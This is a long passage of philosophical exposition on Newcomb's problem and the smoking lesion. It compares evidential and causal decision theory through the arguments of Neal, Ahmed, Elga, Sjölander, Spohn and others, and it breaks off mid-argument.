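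Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, agrees that Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. Someone might ask a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are you dying?" She can reply that having the lesion is not her fault and that people who abstain give up a pleasure for nothing.

Suppose that half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 90 per cent get cancer. Of those who do not, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. It follows that 74 per cent of smokers and 26 per cent of abstainers get cancer. If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 100, a simple application of EDT gives:

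V(smoke) = 1 − 0.74 × 100 = −73

V(abstain) = −0.26 × 100 = −26

EDT seems to tell Susan to abstain. CDT tells her to smoke, because smoking adds 1 whether or not she has the lesion.

Defenders of EDT usually respond with the tickle defence. They argue that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, a "tickle", which Susan can notice before she decides. Suppose everyone with the lesion has a craving and nobody else does. If Susan notices a craving, her chance of cancer is 0.9 whatever she does, so smoking is worth −89 and abstaining −90. If she notices none, smoking is worth −9 and abstaining −10. Either way, EDT recommends smoking. The defence works whenever the common cause operates through beliefs and desires that the agent knows about.

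Neal finds the tickle defence perhaps too clever. He suspects that people first judge the case causally and then use the defence to try to remove causes from their reasoning. He also agrees with Ahmed that a case where someone can feel the tickle does not separate the two theories.

He therefore describes a lesion that makes people more likely to get cancer and more likely to use a decision rule such as CDT, which recommends smoking. Everyone wants to smoke, wants much more to avoid cancer, and knows from a randomized trial that smoking is harmless. Interviews show no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and abstainers. Susan then has no craving from which she could infer her risk in advance. She learns which rule she follows by deciding, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining.

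Ahmed regards such a lesion as absurd. He argues that a realistic lesion would also lead people who had never heard of the correlation to smoke. Those people would make the same choice under EDT and CDT, so the lesion could not be working through their decision rule. Neal replies that his story contains no such people. In it, everyone at first mistakenly believed that smoking and cancer had a non-causal correlation. That belief led people with different decision rules to behave differently, which produced a real correlation. Ellery Eells, another defender of EDT, objected that a lesion could not change which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that people who try to be rational can still be mistaken about which rule to use.

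Neal supports his verdict with a more ordinary comparison. Suppose you notice that people who make what you consider rational decisions get cancer unusually often, perhaps because a gene affects both reasoning and health. He doubts that you would try to avoid cancer by making decisions you consider irrational. But he admits that this judgement is intuitive, and a defender of EDT might abstain from smoking. Agreement about the original case does not settle Neal's version, because the tickle defence lets EDT recommend smoking only in the original. Neal also finds it less clear that abstainers "could have done better" in his version, because they would have had to reason in a way that is rare among people without the lesion.

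### One forecast for everyone

Neal next describes an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the Predictor estimates q, the share of a population who would take one box, instead of forecasting each person's choice. If q is above one half, it puts $1,000,000 in everyone's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. Participants learn a number R and know that q is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

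A participant who considers these equally likely, and herself typical, can treat her own choice as a sample of one from the population. If she takes one box, the probability that the opaque box is full is:

P(full | one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

By the same reasoning, if she takes both, the probability that it is empty is R. EDT therefore values the options exactly as it does in the standard problem. With R = 0.8, the actual payments are:

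| | One-boxers receive | Two-boxers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Population where 80 per cent one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Population where 20 per cent one-box | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers always get $1,000 more than the one-boxers in their own population, even though two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich. Both expectations are reasonable, since each person's choice is evidence about the majority. If we pooled equal numbers of people from the two populations, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers come from the population in which every box is full.

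Participants must know little about how others choose and have no reason to think they are unusual. Neal suggests recruiting from a group such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week, since few people have any idea how often its members one-box.

This case is awkward for EDT, which recommends one-boxing even to people who know that every two-boxer in their population will leave with more than every one-boxer. It is less awkward for someone whose reason for one-boxing in the standard problem is that one-boxers there do better on average than two-boxers in the same population. They do better because forecasts in the standard problem differ between individuals.

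But if the Predictor uses categories, that advantage disappears within each category. In Neal's two-category example, the Predictor fills 13.9 per cent of the boxes in category X and every box in category Y. In X, one-boxers average about $139,000 and two-boxers about $140,000. In Y, one-boxers receive $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,001,000. One-boxers do better overall only because they belong to Y far more often, so the common-cause explanation accounts for the whole gap with this type of Predictor.

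### Learning the common cause

Participants usually won't know which common causes link their choice to the forecast. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, ancestry and the books they have read. The Predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, and might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant can only guess which differences matter, and why. Neal argues that she would take both boxes if she knew the details, whatever they were, so she should take both without knowing them. He thinks one-boxing appeals to people partly because they cannot picture so many possible causes at once.

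The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument using a single cause. Suppose the Predictor detects a gene variant that inclines people to take one box or two, and you could take a genetic test before choosing. From the result, you would know that the opaque box was full if you had the one-boxing variant and empty if you had the other, and you would take both boxes either way. Pollock concluded that you should take both without the test, and should not pay $500 for it.

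Ahmed objects that these are different decision problems. Your choice is a sign of what the box contains before the test but not afterwards, so the right choice may be different. He argues that assuming this change makes no practical difference amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

The objection does show that Pollock's argument depends on a premise that defenders of EDT reject. Neal responds that rejecting it commits them to endorsing behavior that seems to him clearly irrational. In his story about the decision-rule lesion, he thinks EDT implies that people should pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result.

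Whether EDT gives this advice depends on what paying is a sign of. In Pollock's gene case, let R = 0.9 and suppose that half the population has each variant. If paying for the test is as strong a sign of the one-boxing variant as taking one box is, EDT values paying for the test at 900,000 + 1,000 − 500 = 900,500. Taking one box without the test is worth 900,000, so EDT recommends buying information that will not affect the choice. If paying is not a sign of either variant, paying for the test is worth only 500,500. Even a free test would be worth only 501,000, so EDT recommends refusing it and taking one box. Both recommendations are odd, though neither is contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

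### Common factors in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Neal explains correlation between prisoners in the same way. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. Each can secretly cancel the payment she arranged and take $1,000 for herself. They care only about money, cannot communicate, and will never face this situation again.

Alice and Sue come from a population in which some share q would cooperate by leaving the other person's payment alone. Factors such as education influence q, but Alice does not know all of these factors or their effects. If she cooperates, she has evidence that q is high and that Sue will probably cooperate too.

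Neal represents Alice's initial uncertainty about q with a Beta(a,a) distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown proportion. It is roughly what she would believe after watching 2a people in this situation, half of whom cooperated. She begins by giving Sue a 1/2 chance of cooperating. If Alice cooperates, this becomes

(a + 1)/(2a + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2)

and if she defects, it falls by the same amount. Writing δ for the shift, EDT values cooperation above defection by 2δ × 1,000,000 − 1,000.

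| a | Equivalent number of earlier cases | Shift δ | EDT's advantage for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.167 | $332,333 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0238 | $46,619 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.00249 | $3,975 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00025 | −$500 |

EDT stops recommending cooperation when Alice's knowledge is equivalent to about 1,000 earlier cases. If she knew q exactly, her choice would give her no evidence about Sue, even if the same causes had shaped them both. The threshold of 1,000 cases is high because the prizes are so unequal. With the prison sentences in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, EDT recommends cooperation only above two-thirds confidence that the partner will make the same choice, so the two options already tie at a = 1.

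Cooperators do not actually do better in a single population. If Neal's embezzlers are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 worse off on average. They can do better overall only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation, and people are paired within their own group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size:

| | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
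| Group where 80 per cent cooperate | $800,000 | $801,000 |
| Group where 20 per cent cooperate | $200,000 | $201,000 |
| Both groups together | $680,000 | $321,000 |

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Cooperators do worse in each group but better overall, because most of them come from the group where partners usually cooperate. If b is the overall base rate of cooperation, cooperators are more likely than defectors to have a cooperative partner by

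Var(q) / (b(1 − b))

where Var(q) is the variance of the cooperation rate between groups. In the example, this is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, worth $360,000, from which cooperators lose $1,000. If every group had the same rate, they would only lose the $1,000.

Alice's uncertainty enters her calculation in the same way as real differences between groups. The variance of Beta(a,a) is 1/(8a + 4), and dividing it by 1/4 gives 1/(2a + 1), which is 2δ. If she follows EDT, she therefore values cooperating as though it could help determine which group she came from. Neal thinks she should defect, because she has no control over that. He attributes any discomfort with this conclusion to a moral intuition that people should not be as selfish as Alice and Sue.

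Ahmed disagrees about what Alice should do, but accepts that she and Sue may be alike because of a shared cause. He argues that the tickle defence fails if Alice and Sue share an unpredictable process of deliberation. Alice could know all her desires and inclinations and still not learn the outcome of that process until she decided. Neal agrees, but finds it odd that Ahmed allows a common cause to affect deliberation here after dismissing a lesion that affects people's decision rule.

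Neal also gives a voting example in which the evidential reasoning is less appealing. A voter is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She supports the liberal candidate. She regards her decision to vote as a sign that other conscientious people will vote, but not as a sign of anyone else's turnout. Most conscientious people support the conservative, so her voting would be bad news, and under EDT she should stay at home. If she is selfish, she should probably stay at home under CDT too, but because voting takes time and one vote is very unlikely to matter.

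### A difficulty with deterministic laws

In the common-cause explanation, the two-boxer holds the past fixed and works out what would follow from each possible act. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) shows that this creates a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the laws and the state of the world at one time settle everything that happens at other times.

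Elga's proof covers every "suppositional" theory, meaning any theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent does it:

U(A) = Σ P_A(w) × v(w)

Here w runs over possible worlds, v(w) is the value of world w, and P_A gives the probabilities after supposing act A. In EDT, supposing an act means treating it as something learned, while in most versions of CDT it means considering what would happen if the agent did it. Elga takes this general framework from James Joyce, a causal decision theorist.

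The proof uses two problems. Let D be a set of deterministic laws that you think more likely than not to be true. In the betting problem, you raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

In the other problem, let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that you raise your hand now. You receive a large prize M if H is true, whatever you do, and a small bonus T for keeping your hand down. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the truth of H in place of a full box. You cannot affect the world in 1900, so keeping your hand down dominates.

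A suppositional theory gives the following probabilities:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because if D is true, you raise your hand exactly when H is true. To recommend raising it in the betting problem, the theory needs

a > d + f

To recommend keeping it down in the other problem, it needs

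M(a + b) < Md + T

Dominance reasoning applies however small T is compared with M, so a + b ≤ d. Combining the inequalities gives d + f < a ≤ d − b, so b + f < 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no suppositional theory gives both recommendations.

The proof works because the past and the laws together allow only one act. To suppose the other act, you have to suppose a different past or different laws. According to *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), the standard way to assess such suppositions is to change the laws. Under CDT, people should then deny Newtonian physics however confident they are that it is true. The paper proposes keeping CDT but changing how it handles these suppositions, for example by allowing impossible worlds.

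Elga lists other responses. A causal theorist could accept that choices influence which laws hold, or reject two-boxing in this one strange case. Joyce denies that dominance reasoning applies to a very similar case. The remaining option is to find a causal theory that is not suppositional. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, nothing the participant cares about depends on the exact laws of nature or the complete state of the world in 1900. Elga's proof therefore does not undermine the two-boxers' account of why one-boxers are rich, but it shows that "hold the past fixed" cannot be a rule for every decision.

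In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) rejects Elga's assumption that the agent evaluates both problems with the same initial probabilities. Following Brian Skyrms, Fusco lets the agent's probabilities change during deliberation. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor. You may be confident that D is true without knowing what it predicts about your hand. As you become inclined to raise your hand, you should become more confident that D predicted this, and so that H is true. If you instead become inclined to keep it down, you should become less confident in H.

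Deliberation tends in opposite directions in the two problems, so you may end up with different probabilities in each. If you do, a has a different value in each inequality, and Elga's contradiction no longer follows. But different probabilities are not enough for a theory that also holds H fixed in the betting problem. Such a theory makes H equally likely under both suppositions, so a + b equals d, and a can never exceed d + f. A causal theorist who follows Fusco must therefore also explain what should stay fixed when you suppose the act you are about to reject.

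## Choosing a disposition instead of an act

The common-cause explanation treats a participant's disposition as a fixed fact that the Predictor discovers, but dispositions also have causes. A teacher can persuade students to one-box, and people can sometimes train themselves to do so. If this happens before the Predictor examines them, the Predictor may detect the new disposition and fill the box because of it. One-boxers' wealth then has an ordinary cause that somebody could have controlled, which is the disposition rather than the later act of leaving $1,000 behind.

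### Sjölander's model

Sjölander gives this idea an exact form. His model of Newcomb's problem has six variables:

- G, the background facts that the Predictor uses, such as age, sex and education
- D, the decision theory that the person follows
- M, the person's own beliefs about how the situation works
- Y, the prediction (0 for one-boxing, 1 for two-boxing)
- A, the act (0 for one-boxing, 1 for two-boxing)
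- U, the money that the person receives

An equation fixes each variable from its causes:

G := f_G(ε_G)

D := f_D(G, ε_D)

M := f_M(G, D, ε_M)

Y := f_Y(G, D, ε_Y)

A := f_A(D, M, G, ε_A)

U := x × A + z × (1 − Y)

The sign ":=" means that the variables on the right cause the one on the left. Each ε stands for everything else that influences a variable, and the model assumes these terms are statistically independent. The small prize x is $1,000 and the large prize z is $1,000,000. The functions can take any form, so the model doesn't assume any particular way of predicting or reasoning.

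D appears in the equation for Y because the Predictor may observe things that a person's decision theory influences, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from D to Y, but still none from A to Y.

If someone intervenes on the act, two-boxing adds $1,000 as usual. Sjölander argues that this compares acts, whereas we should compare decision theories by what would happen if people followed them. He imagines a policy-maker who can instil one theory in a whole population, perhaps through education, and wants people to do as well as possible on average. The measure is E(U(d)), the average payoff if D were set to d for everyone.

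Sjölander proves that on this measure CDT does at least as well as any other theory that leads everyone to the same act. The proof assumes that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that a theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. The smoking lesion satisfies the second assumption, since adopting a decision theory does not give anyone a lesion. Newcomb's problem may not satisfy it, because D can also affect the payoff through the prediction.

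### The threshold

Setting everyone's decision theory to d gives an average payoff of

E(U(d)) = x × P(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − P(Y(d) = 1))

where A(d) and Y(d) are the act and the prediction that would result. Followers of CDT all take both boxes. Followers of EDT all take one, as long as the Predictor is accurate enough. Therefore:

E(U(CDT)) = x + z × (1 − P(Y(CDT) = 1))

E(U(EDT)) = z × (1 − P(Y(EDT) = 1))

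Let Δ be the amount by which instilling CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing:

Δ = P(Y(CDT) = 1) − P(Y(EDT) = 1)

Subtracting one payoff from the other gives

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ

Instilling the two-boxing theory is therefore better only if Δ < x/z, which is 0.001 with these prizes.

Suppose the Predictor uses only age and sex. Teaching people a decision theory changes neither, so Δ = 0, and a population of two-boxers would be $1,000 per person better off than a population of one-boxers. Now suppose the Predictor also watches people's faces, and that following CDT instead of EDT makes a two-boxing forecast one percentage point more likely. Then Δ = 0.01. One-boxers gain $10,000 on average from finding the million more often and lose the $1,000 they leave behind, so on average they are $9,000 better off.

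The same threshold applies to any pair of theories in which one recommends one-boxing and the other two-boxing, if the Predictor responds in the same way to all theories that recommend the same act. Sjölander assumes that the Predictor does, but this could be false. Followers of one two-boxing theory might be harder to predict than followers of another, and would then find the million more often.

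### Why accuracy does not determine Δ

In Sjölander's notation, the earlier condition for EDT to recommend one-boxing, R₁ + R₂ > 1.001, becomes

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z

This condition has the same threshold as the condition on Δ, but a different left side. Here the left side is the difference between existing two-boxers and one-boxers in how often the Predictor expects them to two-box, which is 0.8 at R = 0.9. Δ is how much changing people's decision theory would affect how often the Predictor expects them to two-box, and it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

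For example, suppose half of a country's people live in the north and half in the south. Ninety per cent of northerners and 10 per cent of southerners follow a one-boxing theory. One Predictor forecasts one-boxing for all northerners and two-boxing for all southerners. Another ignores where people live and uses a brain scan that correctly identifies a person's theory nine times in ten.

| | Predictor uses region | Predictor uses brain scan |
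|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for both choices | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Existing one-boxers' average lead | $799,000 | $799,000 |
| Δ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average if everyone followed a one-boxing theory | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Average if everyone followed a two-boxing theory | $501,000 | $101,000 |

To tell these Predictors apart, researchers would have to learn how each one works, or assign decision theories to people at random before the examination and see whether the forecasts changed. Counting how often each Predictor had been right about one-boxers and two-boxers would not be enough.

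Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also proposes testing decision theories by their effects, much as a pharmacologist tests drugs. One-boxers and two-boxers then disagree about what the experiment should vary. Two-boxing wins if it varies acts, and one-boxing wins if it varies decision theories. Greene thinks the second result follows from the description of the problem, because an accurate Predictor will usually be right about followers of either theory. But this holds only if the Predictor stays accurate after someone changes people's theories, and the Predictor who relies on region does not.

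Greene could reply that the case with the regional Predictor is a medical problem, so Greene's test would recommend taking both boxes. In the smoking lesion, Susan's decision theory has no effect on whether she has the lesion, so the test recommends smoking. Greene adds that if her theory did affect the lesion, her problem would be a classic Newcomb problem and not a medical one. But by that standard, many cases that meet Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem, including some with category Predictors, would no longer count as Newcomb problems.

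A population-wide test can also give a different answer from a test on one person. Neal's category Predictor learns one-boxing rates from a sample. If it forecasts each category's majority choice, it would fill every box if a campaign turned everyone into one-boxers before it took the sample. A person who converted alone would hardly affect the sample and would usually just lose $1,000. Each person benefits from other people's dispositions and would do slightly better to remain a two-boxer while everyone else converted. Sjölander's model does not cover this possibility because its agents act independently of one another.

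### Precommitment and self-modification

A follower of CDT who hears about the problem before the examination can also decide whether to become a reliable one-boxer. If the Predictor uses the brain scan, doing so raises that person's expected winnings by $799,000. Because the change of disposition causes the increase, CDT recommends making it, even if that means paying anything up to that amount. More generally, becoming a one-boxer is worth zΔ − x, where Δ is now the effect on that person's own forecast. This comes to $9,000 when Δ = 0.01, and −$1,000 with the regional Predictor.

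The article *The Newcomb Problem* divides the situation into two stages. Before the Predictor has gathered its information, a person can still influence the contents of the opaque box and should commit to one-boxing. After that, the rational choice is to take both boxes.

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes the first half of this advice as uncontroversial for anyone able to follow it. Binding means committing oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. In Schwarz's view, it turns a person's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational person might therefore end up one-boxing, but could not rationally decide to one-box when the time came.

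Commitment may also explain why some people favour one-boxing. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned evidentially. Many agreed that their reasons also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that committing to one box would make the Predictor likely to put a million in it. This is one teacher's impression of a class, but it suggests that some one-boxers have a causal reason and are imagining an earlier decision than the one the problem describes.

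People can also commit to one-boxing without becoming automatons, for example by signing a contract before the examination that requires them to pay a friend $2,000 if they take both boxes. Two-boxing would then leave them $1,000 worse off than one-boxing, so CDT would recommend one-boxing even after the prediction. The contract avoids any conflict between the disposition and the act, but only by changing the payoffs.

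A resolution to one-box is less reliable. Neal allows participants to think about the problem before the examination, but they remain free to reconsider in the second room. If a follower of CDT resolves to one-box and then reconsiders, the argument for taking the extra $1,000 will be as strong as before. A Predictor who foresees this will leave the box empty.

Viger and colleagues argue that rational people do not reconsider in this way. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has left the club. The comparison works well for the period before the prediction, since a golfer who plans to stop at impact will probably swing badly, and a participant who plans to switch may reveal that plan. But switching after the prediction does not change it, just as stopping the club after a good swing does not bring the ball back. Neal replies that people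 do sometimes reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

A computer program that can rewrite its own code might bind itself more reliably than a person can. According to *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. The causal argument supports a more limited change. If a program rewrites itself on 1 March, it has a reason to become a one-boxer for Predictors who examine it after that date. It has no causal reason to one-box for a Predictor who examined it in February, or who made the forecast before the program existed. The new program's choice would therefore depend on when it was examined, which timeless and updateless decision theory would treat as irrelevant.

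### Moving the decision before the prediction

Some one-boxers in online discussions argue that CDT already recommends one-boxing if we apply it before the Predictor makes its prediction. They imagine a deterministic participant whose state the Predictor examines to work out what the participant will do. Only one choice is possible by the time this participant starts to deliberate, so these one-boxers conclude that CDT should apply before the examination, when the participant's state was still open. Setting that state influences both the prediction and the act, so CDT recommends the state that leads to one-boxing.

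In Sjölander's model, this means intervening on D instead of A. The calculation is correct if Δ is large enough, but it applies to someone who can still change D. If determinism means that participants have no real choice in the second room, they had none earlier either, because still earlier events determined their state. A participant who first hears of the problem in the second room still has to reason about it. If she reasons as though she were setting her state before the examination, she is no longer judging her act by its effects, and her reasoning is closer to timeless decision theory.

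### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) considers whether people should one-box even if they never had a chance to commit. He starts with a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argue that it is not a flaw in a theory if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

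One of their examples is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Accepting one more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she does better to accept each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple without the penalty.

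Meacham does not accept Eve's inability to bind herself as an excuse. An agent who can bind herself has more options, and so faces a different decision problem. Telling Eve that she would have done well with this ability only tells her that she would have done well in another situation. Her inability would be a reasonable excuse if no rule could help agents like her, but some rules can, such as doing whatever you would have bound yourself to do.

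To state this exactly, Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy, CS, as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem. The value of a strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here each wᵢ is a possible world, ic gives the agent's initial probabilities, and iu gives her initial utilities. The colon can be read evidentially or causally. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. She doesn't need willpower, foresight or a prior plan. What she has learned still matters, because a strategy can assign different acts to people with different beliefs.

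Meacham's rule goes further than Edward McClennen's resolute choice, on which people should carry out resolutions they have actually made. Greene points out that resolute choice still recommends two-boxing to people who hear about the problem only after the prediction. Meacham's rule can recommend one-boxing to them because it uses the commitment they would have made.

But Greene doubts that the causal version succeeds. Committing to one box can cause a benefit only if the prediction has not yet been made. The initial probabilities are those of someone with no evidence, who does not know the date and so cannot tell whether it has been made. Let p be the initial probability that the prediction still lies in the future. If the Predictor is nearly perfect, a one-boxing strategy is better only if p × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or p > 0.001. The probability p plays the same role as Δ in Sjölander's threshold.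 Greene sees no good way to decide what p should be.

Even if someone could settle the value of p, the rule would require participants to ignore their knowledge that the prediction has already been made. This makes it more like updateless decision theory than a causal explanation of why one-boxing would help someone in the second room. Meacham also admits that the rule has odd results. Under the rule, an alcoholic who expects to drink if she goes to a bar should still go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

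### When a good disposition leads to a bad act

The main objection to the dispositional account is that a disposition worth having can sometimes lead to acts that are not worth doing. David Gauthier, who defended dispositions to cooperate, held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell argues against this view with a story adapted from Derek Parfit.

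Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that gives him an equally visible disposition to ignore threats, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both. Joe was right to take the pill, but ignoring this threat was a terrible decision.

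Two-boxers can say the same about one-boxing. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that a rational person never envies someone else's "mere choices". He imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who envies the one-boxer Irene. Chappell replies that Rachel does not envy Irene's choice, but wishes she had had Irene's disposition during the examination and had then unexpectedly taken both boxes. At R = 0.9, someone who did this would average $901,000, compared with Irene's $900,000.

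Whether anyone could plan to do this depends on how well the Predictor detects such plans. Sjölander considers theories that recommend two-boxing with some probability p. If the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for their followers with probability q(p), the average payoff is

E(U) = xp + z(1 − q(p))

Let p be the probability that the agent two-boxes and q the probability that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing. Raising p by one percentage point earns $10, but raising q by one percentage point costs $10,000. Planning to break a commitment to one-box therefore pays only where q rises less than a thousandth as fast as p. If q equals p, any such plan loses money. If the Predictor always forecasts the more likely act, the best plan is to two-box slightly less than half the time, which earns almost $1,000,500. Someone who sincerely intended to one-box and changes her mind after the prediction still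 gains $1,000.

*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a large sum tonight if you now intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin. In Burgess's view, both problems show that people can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. People who know they will have no reason to do the act may find it hard to form the intention, so a way to bind themselves to the act would be useful.

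Some of Chappell's critics reply that his examples, which include a demon who tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality, concern the wrong kind of reward. They argue that a decision theory should only have to cope with a world that responds to what people would do, whatever their reasons. Greene similarly excludes demons who kill followers of CDT, since nobody would judge a flu treatment by a trial in which someone poisoned every patient who received it. Greene adds that Newcomb's Predictor does not reward irrationality as such, because it fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, for whatever reason.

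This reply works for the demon case but not for Joe's, because Tom responds to what Joe would do and Joe still dies. A defender of Joe's disposition can say that the risk of a glitch came with it. Joe is protected only if he would ignore the bomb, because if Tom could tell that Joe would give in to any actual threat, Tom would have no reason to stop making threats. This explains why Joe should take the pill. But once Tom has made the threat, the protection has already failed, and Joe would not restore it by ignoring the threat and dying.

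By Greene's account, Gauthier later retreated to the view that people should follow a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. On this view, Joe should shine the shoes, and a one-boxer whose commitment put a million in the box should still leave the $1,000. Greene objects that the revised rule loses the benefits of commitment when threats are involved, because a threat you would abandon as soon as it failed will not deter anyone who can predict what you will do.

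### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz raises a different problem for binding yourself to one-box in case you ever meet a Predictor. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same as in the original problem, but a demon has tried to find out what you would do in that problem. It puts the million in the opaque box if you would two-box there and leaves it empty if you would one-box. Everyone should take both boxes in this new case. People disposed to two-box in the original problem then receive $1,001,000, and people disposed to one-box receive $1,000.

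Suppose that both predictors are perfect, and that you will face Newcomb's problem with probability n and Newcomb's Revenge with probability v. The one-boxing disposition gains $999,000 in the former and loses $1,000,000 in the latter, so it is worth having only if

n × 999,000 > v × 1,000,000

or roughly when n is greater than v. Schwarz sees no reason to think either case more likely than the other. Nor does it help to exclude demons who respond to people's reasons, because this one responds only to what people would do, although in a different problem.

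A reader of Schwarz's post replied that Newcomb's problem has many everyday counterparts, while Newcomb's Revenge has very few. People often decide whether to trust others by judging their character, and those who would not abuse that trust receive more of it. If so, n is much larger than v, and an honest disposition is beneficial for ordinary causal reasons. Schwarz answered that real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and one another. Someone who keeps a promise for those reasons gets something they value from keeping it, so CDT may recommend keeping it without any appeal to dispositions.

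## Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should one-box

The dispositional account gives a follower of CDT a reason to become a one-boxer before the examination, but no reason to leave the $1,000 afterwards. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that CDT can recommend one-boxing itself. He proposes that people evaluate their decision, meaning the state of mind that leads to the act, instead of the act alone. If the Predictor's forecast responds to that state of mind, the decision causes both the act and the forecast.

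Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to see Lewis's reply, that the riches were reserved for the irrational, as self-pitying. In an earlier article, *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2003), he explains that a repeated version of the problem added to his doubts. Suppose someone faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days. A two-boxer takes both boxes on the last day, because no later rounds depend on her choice. She knows this in advance, so she has no reason to one-box on the 99th day either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. If the Predictor foresees all this, she ends up with $100,000, when a reliable one-boxer would have $100 million. Spohn found this absurd and concluded that the mistake already lay in the single case.

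### Models with and without the decision

An ordinary decision model contains the agent's possible acts and the events that matter to the choice. For Newcomb's problem, it looks like this:

Act → Money ← Prediction

Nothing in the model causes the act. Spohn argues that people can decide whether to do something without knowing how likely they are to do it, so the model should not include probabilities for acts. It then cannot include causes of acts either, because an arrow into the act would require a probability for the act given its cause. In this model, the participant's choice does not affect the probability of a one-boxing prediction, so two-boxing dominates as usual.

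A reflexive decision model adds the agent's decision situation, which consists of the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead to the act. Each act has exactly one decision as its direct cause, but a decision can have other effects too. People often reveal their intentions through their expressions and gestures, for example. Spohn says that his whole argument depends on such side effects. His reflexive model of Newcomb's problem is:

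Act ← Decision → Prediction

The act and the prediction still determine the money. All the arrows run forward in time if the decision comes before the prediction.

Eells had introduced reflexive models in 1982, but with a different graph:

Act ← Decision ← Unknown factor → Prediction

In Eells's graph, the decision has no influence on the prediction. Eells could therefore use the tickle defence to argue that participants should take both boxes, because they already know their own decision situation. Spohn agrees, provided the graph is correct.

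He illustrates the difference with the smoking lesion, which in his version is a gene. He accepts the usual verdict that a person with the gene should smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, other than through smoking, he thinks a rational person would avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke.

### Evaluating the decision

Suppose the Predictor reads decisions correctly nine times in ten, and people do what they have decided to do. Deciding to take one box then has the same $799,000 advantage as a one-boxing disposition. This is an ordinary causal advantage, because changing the decision would change the forecast. Deciding on one box and then taking both would earn another $1,000, but Spohn does not count this as an option, because a person who planned to do it would not really have decided on one box.

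Spohn also wants the ordinary model, without the decision, to recommend one-boxing. To get there, he removes the decision from the reflexive graph and adds an arrow to preserve the correlation that it produced. He then deletes any arrows into the act, as CDT requires. The direction of the added arrow is crucial. Arrows normally run from earlier events to later ones, so this one would run from the prediction to the act, and the last step would delete it. Spohn instead stipulates that it runs from the act to the prediction:

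Act → Prediction

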